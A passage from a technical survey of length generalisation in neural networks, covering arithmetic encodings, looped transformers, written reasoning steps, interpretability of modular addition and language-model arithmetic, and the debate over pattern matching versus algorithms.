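| Reversed digits with index hints | a8b5c7d4+a6b1c3d2=a4b7c0d7 |

Reversing the digits helps with the carry. The network then writes the 4 first, which depends only on the 8 and the 6, rather than the leading digit, which may depend on every column. The next digit depends on the 5, the 1 and the carry. The network can recover the carry from the previous column, because adding 8 and 6 and writing a 4 must leave a 1 to carry. Each answer digit therefore depends on only two columns and the last digit written, however long the numbers are.

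*Index hints* are letters that mark matching columns. In the last format, once the network has written the hint c, it can find the two earlier c's and add the digits that follow them, 7 and 3, to the carry of 0. Each letter occurs only once per number, so there is one match in each. In training, the letters start from a random point in a fixed list, so that the network also learns from short sums to use the hints that long sums need. The hints double the number of tokens, which can make training take up to four times as much compute.

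Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined reversed digits and hints with randomised positions and an encoding called FIRE. FIRE divides a logarithm of the distance between two tokens by a logarithm of the current position, and a small network converts the result into an adjustment to the attention score. The ratio is always between 0 and 1, so it stays within the training range even when the input is longer. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, their best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without the hints, none of the four encodings they compared generalised to longer sums. With hints but the usual digit order, even FIRE became less accurate beyond 60 digits.

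The same information can go into the positional encoding instead of the text. McLeish and colleagues did this with Abacus, an encoding that marks each digit's place in its number. During training, the count of places starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so 20-digit numbers also train the vectors for much higher places. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add numbers of up to 120 digits. When McLeish and colleagues also reused the same layers and fed the original input back into each of them, average accuracy on sums beyond the training range, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%.

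Position coupling gives the same position number to all the digits that belong together. In the example sum, the units digits 8, 6 and 4 might all have position 9, and the tens digits 5, 1 and 7 position 8. The starting number again varies at random in training. Cho and colleagues count a length as solved if the median run gets more than 95% of sums exactly right. One-layer networks trained on up to 10 digits solved sums of up to 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200, the longest the position numbers allowed. These figures may somewhat overstate performance, because Cho and colleagues used error on 200-digit sums to choose which saved version of each network to test. Six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones, perhaps because a larger network has more room for shortcuts that fit only the training lengths.

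The next table compares these results with three earlier ones listed in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024). The rows use different standards of success, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Method | Trained to | Works to |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits, no positional encoding | 8 digits | 9 digits |
| The same, with random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 11 digits |
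| Index hints, no positional encoding | 30 digits | 45 digits |
| Reversed digits, index hints and randomised FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits (best of ten runs) |
| Abacus | 20 digits | 120 digits |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits |

### How much depends on the random start

The best result from ten runs doesn't show how much the runs differ. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same sums in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly and were perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits, but they differed sharply on longer sums. According to McLeish and colleagues, the results in that study ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

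The order of the training examples also affected accuracy on long sums. Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of the data, and found large differences between orders even with the same initial weights. Some sets of initial weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, even though accuracy on short ones stayed perfect.

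Their method can therefore extend the range by a factor of 2.5, but one should not expect this from a single run. Finding a good run requires testing on long sums with known answers. For addition, an ordinary program can easily supply those answers, but for a task that nobody can already solve at greater length, there would be no known answers to test against.

Carrying apparently did not explain the difference between good and bad runs, since errors were about as common in sums without carries as in sums with them. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the errors in 100-digit answers were single-digit mistakes.

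### Running the same layers more times

Running a looped transformer for more passes gives it more computation steps, which better position encodings do not. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) let the number of passes grow with input length.

Binary addition shows how one repeated operation can solve a task. At each pass, add two numbers column by column without carrying, and write the carries as a second number, moved one place to the left. The next pass does the same to the two numbers that result. For 1011 + 0110:

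| Pass | Column sums without carries | Carries, moved one place left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01101 | 00100 |
| 2 | 01001 | 01000 |
| 3 | 00001 | 10000 |
| 4 | 10001 | 00000 |

No carries remain after the fourth pass, so the answer is 10001. An *n*-digit sum never needs more than *n* + 1 passes. Fan and colleagues wrote short RASP-L programs for a single pass of addition, parity and copying binary strings. None of these three tasks has a known RASP-L program without a loop.

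In training, the network gets the correct final answer and the number of passes, but no intermediate results. It has to finish a six-digit sum in six passes and a seven-digit sum in seven. After six passes on the longer sum, one more identical pass must therefore be able to finish it. This favours an operation that makes steady progress over one tuned to a particular length. Each pass also receives the original input again, so the network does not lose it.

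After training on inputs of fewer than 20 symbols, these networks were nearly perfect at parity on strings of more than 40 bits. They were also nearly perfect at addition and copying about ten symbols beyond the training range, where ordinary transformers failed. In these tests, Fan and colleagues told the network how many passes to make. They also tested a method that doesn't need this number, in which the network runs for many passes and they keep the output to which it gave the highest probability. This worked well when they chose one pass for all test inputs of the same length. Choosing a pass separately for each input worked almost as well on addition and copying, where the answer stays the same once the network reaches it, but worse on tasks where further passes change the output.

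*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* reports that training with exactly *n* passes for *n* symbols gives unreliable results. Each input length trains the network at only one depth, and the answer one pass earlier or later can be quite different. One remedy is to vary the number of passes at random by up to five in either direction, so that the network learns to give consistent answers at neighbouring passes. Another is to train a small extra component to choose when to stop, with a higher reward for lower error at the chosen pass. The next table gives average exact match on lengths from 20 to 60 after training on lengths below 20. In each case the network stopped by its own rule, without using the correct answer.

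| Task | *n* passes | *n* passes, varied by up to 5 | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Balanced brackets | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| Listing the distinct symbols | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

Both remedies also reduced the variation between runs on every task. On copying, however, learned stopping lowered the average, so training had consistently settled on a method that does not extend far. Agreement between neighbouring passes makes an answer stable but not necessarily correct.

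Extra passes can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied networks that decide which points in a graph are connected by a path. They trained a simplified attention layer with three passes on chains of four points. When run for six passes, the trained layer got every answer right on chains of 16 points. With fewer passes it missed some connections, and with more it reported connections that did not exist.

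For this simplified layer, they could work out why. After *t* passes its output is

*E* + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (*P*^(3ᵗ) − *E*).

Here *P* is a matrix that mixes each point with its neighbours, so *P* raised to the power 3ᵗ spreads information along paths of up to 3ᵗ links. *E* is a matrix that treats every pair of points alike, and γ is a number set by training. If γ were exactly 1, extra passes would only carry information further. But three passes do not carry it far enough even on the training graphs, and the γ that gives the lowest average error is slightly below 1. Because the exponent roughly triples with each pass, the second term eventually becomes negligible, leaving *E*, in which all points look connected. Training with more passes moves γ closer to 1 and widens the range of safe depths. The exact limits apply only to this layer, which lacks the feed-forward network and the usual conversion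 of scores into attention weights.

The log-depth recurrent units described earlier need no stopping rule, because the input length fixes the number of rounds. Their design favours a combining operation that is close to associative. With an associative operation, combining *a* with *b* and then with *c* gives the same result as combining *a* with the pair *bc*, so grouping symbols in pairs gives the same result as reading them in order. On finite-state tasks, the units were trained on 40 symbols and still succeeded at 500. On nested lists of arithmetic operations, however, they became less accurate beyond the training lengths, as did every other design in that comparison.

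### Which written steps extend

Written steps also let a model do more work on a longer input. In 2022, Cem Anil and colleagues found in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly to longer inputs regardless of model size, but that showing a pretrained model a few examples with written steps in its prompt helped a great deal. Kraus and colleagues cite many later studies, on logic, planning and other tasks, in which accuracy still dropped sharply as the problems or the steps got longer.

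Badly chosen intermediate steps can replace one difficulty with another. A model that writes the running parity after each bit can easily compute each update, but it must also find the next unread bit of the input. Copying a string with repeated symbols poses the same problem of keeping one's place, and transformers do not learn to do this on strings longer than those in training.

Kraus and colleagues designed a format that avoids the search. The model alternates between *even* and *odd*, starting with *even*, and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. For the input 1101, the model writes *even*, *odd*, *even*, *odd*. It only has to compare two counts and look at the last word, both of which C-RASP can express. Networks trained this way on strings of up to 30 bits stayed accurate up to 60 bits, while networks trained on a plainer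 set of steps failed.

Kraus and colleagues treat memory in a similar way. A model would normally have to find the latest assignment to a variable to know its current value, and searching for the most recent occurrence of a symbol is another operation that transformers fail to extend to longer inputs. If the steps record changes instead, the model only needs to count. For a variable that went from 0 to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again, the record contains two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the value is now 1. They also label each item in the written steps with its own marker, called a signpost. The model can then find an item by matching its marker, as it does with index hints for digits.

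Both devices are part of a theorem. With a fixed set of tokens and standard positional encodings, any task whose written steps a C-RASP program can generate lies in TC⁰. So although written steps give a transformer extra power, it is not guaranteed to learn to use that power on longer inputs. If the number of signposts grows with the input and the steps record changes, the guarantee extends to any Turing machine computation, and the number of steps is proportional to the machine's running time and the length of its input. Because a real model has a limited context, a finite number of signposts would be enough for it.

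The limited experiments agree with the theorem. On the task of tracking five items, signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well extended it further. Kraus and colleagues report the best three seeds for each format, chosen partly using longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse. Adding signposts to the prompt's examples also generally helped Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller pretrained models, most of all on longer problems.

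### When written steps do harm

Even with a good format, a model may still have to write a long text. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that write a proof before answering with models that answer at once. They generated more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, each with a proof or refutation in the proof-checking language Lean, and fine-tuned pretrained models of several sizes to judge whether a statement is true. The models trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

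Models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered at once on two broad collections, which contain many different statements with fairly short proofs. This was especially true of the larger models. The models that answered at once did better on two narrow collections, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-weight model on statements about fitting pigeons into holes, whose proofs can be exponentially long. Writing a proof generally reduced wrong answers, but when the proofs were long the models often failed to reach an answer.

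The models without proofs did not necessarily have a better procedure for logic, since they only had to answer true or false, and a shortcut may predict the answer within a narrow family of statements. The models that wrote proofs sometimes reached the correct verdict without a valid proof. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan trained their models on a search program's proofs, including its dead ends, so the results may not apply to models that learn to reason in their own way through reinforcement learning. The results do show that writing more steps does not always help, even when the task itself consists of steps.

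### Longer problems without longer answers

A network that is accurate one digit beyond its training range can produce training data for that length. Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer on two million reversed sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers. The network then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits and trained on these answers and the original data. They repeated this with one more digit each round, and the network reached 100 digits with near-perfect accuracy. The same method extended copying from 10 symbols to more than 120. The network had no positional encoding or index hints.

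Nobody checked the network's answers in these two experiments, but it was right so often one digit beyond its range that the occasional error did little damage. On harder tasks, including multiplication and finding paths through mazes, wrong answers in one round became training targets for the next, and the errors accumulated. Lee and colleagues controlled the errors by discarding answers that failed a length check or lost a majority vote, neither of which requires knowing the correct answer.

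By the definition used so far, this is generalisation by a single digit, repeated more than 80 times, rather than length generalisation from 16 digits to 100, because the final network had trained on sums of nearly 100 digits. The correct answers supplied in training stopped at 16 digits, however, so the network's ability to do longer sums came entirely from its own extension of a rule learned on short ones.

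Training on a related task with longer inputs can also extend the range. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on reversed addition up to 16 digits, along with two related tasks up to 32 digits: adding each column without carries, and marking where the carries occur. These networks could often add numbers of up to about 32 digits, whereas networks trained on addition alone failed soon after 16. Subtraction also helped as a related task, but copying the first of the two numbers did not, even though it used the same format and lengths. Having seen the longer positions in training therefore does not by itself explain the gain.

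The transfer extends addition only about as far as the companion task, and it worked best when neither training length was more than twice the other. Some of the five random starts showed little benefit. Nevermann and Gros found that a second task can also do harm, as their networks with rotary encodings mostly became worse at unfamiliar delays when trained on two copying tasks instead of one.

Ordinary text may also act as a companion task. Cai and colleagues took SmolLM, a 360-million-weight language model, and fine-tuned copies saved at different stages of its pretraining. The later copies generalised further on reversed addition and on mazes, although the model had scored close to zero on reversed addition before fine-tuning.

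### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

Researchers use their own knowledge of addition when they reverse the digits and mark the columns. One can object that they have built part of the algorithm into the network or the data, and so deserve some of the credit for the network's success on long sums. This objection is stronger for methods that leave less for the network to learn in training.

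| Method | What the designer supplies | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised positions | A maximum length | The whole method |
| No positional encoding | Nothing | The whole method, including the order of the symbols |
| Reversed digits | The order of work | Which digits belong together, and how to add and carry |
| Index hints, Abacus, position coupling | Which digits belong together | How to add and carry |
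| Looped layers | The number of passes, or a reward for stopping well | What to do in each pass |
| Log-depth units | A preference for associative operations | What to remember and how to combine it |
| Written steps | Every intermediate result | How to get each step from the text so far |
| The network's own answers | Longer problems in order of length | The whole method |
| Related tasks | Long examples of tasks that share some steps | How to reuse those steps |

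The objection applies only weakly to randomised positions, because a maximum length contains no information about how to reverse a string and the network still has to learn the method. It also applies weakly to the preference for associative operations. Every finite-state machine combines its inputs associatively, so the preference does not favour any particular machine. A looped network is given the number of steps to run but still has to learn what to compute, and training it to decide when to stop removes most of that help.

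The objection to hints and place-based encodings is largely right. Cho and colleagues say they aim to inject the known structure of the task, and if the main obstacle in addition is finding the right digits, the designer has removed it. Their results show that a transformer can learn to add and carry from 30-digit sums and apply what it learned correctly at 200 digits, but not that it would discover long addition from plain sums.

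Written steps reveal the most about the algorithm, because the training data spell it out for short inputs. But a network can have a procedure without having found it alone, just as a child who was shown every step of long addition at school can still add. Showing a network the steps also doesn't guarantee that it learns the procedure, as the failure of the plainer parity format shows.

Self-training supplies no part of the algorithm beyond the reversed digits, but someone must present the problems in order of length. Among related tasks, marking the carries supplies a good deal of the algorithm because it is part of long addition. Subtraction supplies less, and general text supplies almost nothing.

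Lee and colleagues raise the more practical difficulty that many of these changes suit a single task, and it is unclear how they would carry over to a language model that has to handle many tasks. For example, encoding each digit's place does not help a model find a route, and a model that can run code hardly needs it even for addition.

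## What trained networks compute inside

Two networks can give the same answers on every test, even with long inputs, and still work differently, as a person and Block's conversation machine would. This difference matters for untested inputs. If researchers can work out a network's method by examining its internals, they may be able to predict where it will fail or prove that it won't.

Researchers mostly study *activations*, the values a network's units take on for a given input. One technique is to train a small classifier to read information from the activations, such as the carry in a sum. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Another technique is to switch off some units and measure what the network can no longer do. A third, *activation patching*, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If copying an activation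 from a run on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68 moves the answer from 158 towards 38, the patched part of the network helps determine the answer.

### How long memorising takes

Training time gives a rougher clue to whether a network has learned a procedure or memorised examples. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small transformer on 12,288 of the 16,384 possible pairs of seven-bit numbers. It learned addition in fewer than 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and multiplication in about 250, and it did almost equally well on the remaining pairs. As a control, they replaced the answers for the same inputs with random bits, which a network can only memorise. After 1,000 epochs, more than 20 times as many as addition took, the network still got only 87.8% of its training answers right.

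The first network is therefore very unlikely to have stored whole sums, but this doesn't show what it did instead. Maltoni and Ferrara next removed from training every pair in which both numbers were between 32 and 95, and accuracy on those sums was 93.7%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they instead removed an equally large group of pairs with similar bit strings. A network using long addition would have handled both groups, because the remaining pairs contain every combination of bits in each column. Maltoni and Ferrara infer that the network converts each number's bits into something like a numerical value, calculates with these values and converts the result back into bits. Such a method would depend on the range of values in training, so there is little reason to expect it to work on longer numbers.

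### Addition on a circle

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of such operations. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no digits to use. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, a network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose before 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. The paper calls this delayed generalisation *grokking*. If training had stopped at 10,000 steps, the network would have seemed able only to memorise. That may be true for some operations. On *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, networks failed to generalise within the training budget even with 95% of the table.

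In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation.

An ordinary clock face illustrates the method with 10 + 3 = 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It then combines them:

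cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, or one o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The score is 1 for one o'clock, 0.866 for twelve and two o'clock, and −1 for seven o'clock.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, almost a tie. The network separates them by using five circles, on which adding 1 moves the point by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. If the circles count equally, its total is 5 and each neighbour's is about −2.

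Several tests support this account. Formulas of this kind explain 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five rotation speeds from the output made the network clearly worse, and removing everything except those five made it slightly better.

Nanda and colleagues then followed the mechanism through training by measuring how well the network did on its training pairs with the five circles removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, removing them made little difference, because the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, it relied on them increasingly, although its error on new pairs stayed high. That error fell suddenly only in the last phase, up to 14,000 epochs, as the memorised answers disappeared. The main cause of this change seems to be *weight decay*, a constant pressure in training towards smaller weights, because the circles need less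 total weight than the stored answers. These networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure, although Power and colleagues' division network did after far longer training.

The network answers nearly 9,000 pairs that it never saw in training, so it has learned a general method rather than a list of answers. But the method works only for one input size. Every input is a pair of symbols from the same 113, so a table of 12,769 entries would give the same answers. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that the trained network cannot handle a different modulus.

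### Two methods for one task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method from the same data. They call adding by rotation the Clock. Networks with constant attention, which cannot easily multiply two activations, instead average the two points. On the clock face, the average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at an angle of 15° from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is one o'clock again. The averages of pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, and these lines divide the circle into slices, so the method is called the Pizza.

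The Pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Using several circles largely solves this, because different pairs are opposite on each one. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles, a Clock network still got every sum right, while a Pizza network got 91.4% right.

It is debatable whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, in which each unit responds to a group of candidate answers and only the right answer belongs to several units' groups at once. Similarly, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. *On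 the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also treats the Clock and the Pizza as two routes through the same calculation. This shared description is enough to show that neither network is a table of answers, but predicting which pairs of inputs a network will handle badly requires the more detailed description that separates the Clock from the Pizza.

### From a tree of strings to a two-state machine

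Unlike modular addition, parity can be tested on inputs longer than those used in training. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network to compute parity on every bit string of up to 10 bits, and it then gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 bits. To find out why, they mapped its memory at each stage of training. They treated each distinct memory as a state and drew arrows to show which state follows after a 0 or a 1.

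At first the map grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string, which is close to a table of instances. An 11-bit string led beyond the tree, where training had not fixed the output. But once the network fitted all its training data, the states began to merge.

Suppose that the strings 0 and 11 come to produce the same memory state in the network. Its next state depends only on its present state and the next symbol, so it must also treat 01 and 111 alike, as well as any longer strings that extend 0 and 11 in the same way. After enough such mergers, every transition leads to an existing state, so the 10,000th symbol moves the network among the same states as the tenth. The answers are right at every length, provided that no string with an even number of 1s has merged with one that has an odd number. Each state then has a definite parity, and a 1 always leads to a state of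 the opposite parity. Van Rossem and Saxe checked all 103,460 pairs that merged and found that both members of every pair required the same outputs whatever symbols followed.

Training does not reward merging directly, but it may cause merging because similar memories produce similar outputs. If two nearby memories need the same output and one already gives it, moving the other closer reduces the error. This theory predicts that merging needs enough data and small enough initial weights, and experiments showed a sharp threshold in both. All the networks fitted the training strings, but their accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from chance to perfect across the threshold.

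Some equivalent states never merged, so the final map had more than the two states that parity needs. A standard method for simplifying finite-state machines reduced it to those two. This gives a reason to expect correct answers at every length, which testing alone cannot do. This reasoning assumes that memories counted as one state stay together however long the input is, and the tests on 10,000 symbols support that assumption. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for other randomly chosen finite-state tasks. But in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found merging only in the attention patterns, not in the vectors at each position, so the explanation does not carry over directly to that model.

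### Many small rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and the mechanisms found inside them are less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, where the feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all other activations in Llama 3 8B with averages, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer on problems the model could already solve. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

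Most of these units follow a simple rule. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Several rules can together determine an answer that no single rule does. For example, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important units to at least one type of rule, although they counted an overlap of just over 60% as enough for a match.

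Switching off all units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was smaller on other problems. The model still solved most of the affected problems, which fits the idea that several rules support each answer. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. But the rules raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

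The rules were already the main mechanism in the earliest saved version of Pythia that was good at arithmetic, at 23,000 training steps, and they built up gradually until training ended at 143,000. Nothing like grokking appeared across the saved versions. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-weight model on arithmetic with the steps written out. The model first learned to follow the steps and later began to retrieve intermediate results directly from memory.

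Other work suggests that the rules are more organised than the word "bag" implies. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent a number as a position on a line combined with positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they appear to add by a version of the Clock. When a number's activations in GPT-J were replaced with values calculated from this description, the new values kept most of the effect of the originals. The description worked less well for division, multiplication and simple equations, so it is incomplete.

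The two accounts are largely compatible. A unit that reads the circle with period 10 will seem to follow a rule about the last digit, and one that reads the line will seem to follow a rule about a range. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, and suggests, from a small sample, that the heuristic units may be parts of these groups. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues have shown that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same circles to add numbers and to work out which month comes six months after August. This reuse makes it less likely that the mechanism is just a collection of tricks for addition.

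However, Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, analysed only sums that fit into single tokens. A model can't add 20-digit numbers using circles with periods up to 100 unless it has another mechanism to carry between tokens, which neither study looked for. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The models they examined date from 2021 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

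### Larger mazes

Some networks trained on small mazes can solve much larger ones, which suggests but does not prove that they have learned an algorithm. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined two such networks from 2022, DT-Net and PI-Net, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Both networks were trained on 9 × 9 mazes and apply the same layers repeatedly. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze, including 100 of size 99 × 99.

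DT-Net's errors suggest that it might be using *dead-end filling*. This algorithm blocks off each dead end, which may create a new one, and repeats until only the route is left. It fails on mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end and stays in the output. DT-Net left the loops in too. On 143,000 mazes with and without loops, its output was identical to that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. The shared errors are especially good evidence because few algorithms would make the same ones, whereas any correct algorithm would find the right route.

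However, all the training mazes started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several openings, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, though dead-end filling still solves such mazes. The failure rate was about the same on larger mazes, so varying only the maze size would not have revealed this weakness. DT-Net uses a rule that scales to large mazes and closely resembles dead-end filling on the kind of maze it was trained on, but is not the same algorithm.

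Inspecting the activations of maze-solving networks did not show whether they had learned a general procedure. DT-Net's activations usually kept alternating between two states, even when its answer was right. PI-Net's activations always stopped changing, but it made more mistakes on large mazes. A network can also produce the same outputs as an algorithm without following the same steps, so Knutson and colleagues say only that DT-Net *emulates* dead-end filling.

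Adding mazes with loops to the training data raised overall accuracy but made the networks worse at larger mazes, and their outputs no longer resembled any algorithm the researchers could identify. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' view that varied training data help rule out false shortcuts. But loops also make the task harder, because dead-end filling no longer solves it. A simple rule that scales may therefore have been harder to find.

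### When researchers find no procedure

Failing to find a procedure inside a network is weak evidence that there is none. Networks learn modular multiplication, for example, but earlier analyses found that they seemed to use every rotation speed at once, with no recognisable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. For a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent reveals that the network uses a few rotation speeds and adds the exponents on circles.

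Finding heuristics does not rule out a procedure either. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) accepts that the same model may also calculate exactly. Researchers can also look for a single step of a procedure. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding mechanisms, includes a search for the carry in two-digit sums, and suggests that some models may not represent it. A model without a carry is not using long addition, but it could use another correct method, as the Clock shows.

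A mechanism that researchers fully understand on short inputs may still fail on long ones. The parity networks keep working because their set of states is closed. To show that a transformer that adds will keep working, researchers would also have to show that attention still finds the right digits among many more tokens.

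## The dispute over pattern matching in large language models

Outside researchers cannot examine the weights of most leading language models, so the argument over whether these models run procedures has mostly been about their answers and the steps they write. Sceptics hold that a model matches parts of a new problem to similar parts of its training text and combines the results. Marcus's *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* quotes the view that "sophisticated pattern matching" explains the models' behaviour better than reasoning does, since just changing the names in a problem can shift their results by about 10%.

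In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus extends the argument from the 1998 copying network to language models. He argues that neural networks tend to break down outside the range of their training data. He also quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose view is milder. Kambhampati thinks that models don't reliably learn any single algorithm, but learn to "approximate the unfolding of an algorithm" over increasing lengths. If either is right, a model should fail on large enough problems even when someone shows it every step.

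### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made the claim precise enough to test. They drew each problem as a graph in which every node is a value that the algorithm computes, with arrows from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49 the graph contains these steps:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28.
3. 28 + 6 = 34.
4. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

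The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of arrows, which here runs from the 9 to 63, to the carried 6, to 34, to 343. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider. Dziri and colleagues proposed that language models solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching", meaning that they recognise parts of the graph that they saw written out as text in training, and string them together without a general method for combining steps.

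In tests by Dziri and colleagues, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Both fell to nearly zero on larger problems. These were the models of early 2023, and they might have been trained on too few multiplication problems, so the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million of them. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger problems when it was also trained on the written steps, and when it was trained far longer in the hope of grokking. The longer training cost $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them.

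The small networks described earlier fail in the same way, but some of them succeed when the steps are written in a better format. Dziri and colleagues accept that a different format might have changed their results too. GPT-3 also groups digits irregularly, which may have made the columns harder to find. The experiment therefore shows that extensive ordinary practice did not give this model a general procedure, but it does not rule out that other training could.

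### Old pieces in new answers

Dziri and colleagues tested the matching hypothesis by counting, for each value in a model's written work, how often the exact and complete computation leading to it had appeared in training. The computations behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones, both in multiplication and in a task about choosing numbers from a list.

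Matching predicts this, but a procedure that sometimes goes wrong would produce roughly the same result. Long multiplication reuses the same hundred single-digit products in every problem, so common pieces at shallow depths are unsurprising. Common pieces at greater depths would be stronger evidence for matching, but the counts there approach zero for both right and wrong answers because the training and test problems don't overlap. Some problems may also have features, such as many zeros, that make them easy and also make their pieces common.

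Dziri and colleagues divided the models' errors into *local errors*, where a step goes wrong although its inputs are right, and *propagation errors*, where a correct step uses a wrong earlier value. Propagation errors were usually more common. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had memorised single steps and could not combine them. But a person who makes one slip in a long multiplication and then carries on correctly also produces a string of propagation errors, so this finding is weak evidence for pattern matching.

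*Restoration errors*, in which a value is right although the step that supposedly produced it is wrong, are harder to reconcile with the model following a procedure. Training included no four-digit by two-digit problems, and 82.3% of the model's correct answers to them came after at least one faulty step. In those cases the model was probably not getting its answer from the steps it wrote. Dziri and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data contained many products without the working. The percentage may be based on few answers, since the fine-tuned model did so badly on unfamiliar sizes.

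The models also learned shortcuts that can give part of the answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. So a model can get the first and last digits right without doing the multiplication, much as the heuristics found inside language models narrow down the possible answers to a sum.

### Errors that accumulate

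*Faith and Fate* also contains a theoretical argument. Suppose a task applies one step over and over, each application has a chance ε of going wrong, and a wrong value has a chance of at most *c* of becoming right again by luck. If *s*ₙ is the chance of having the right value after *n* steps, then

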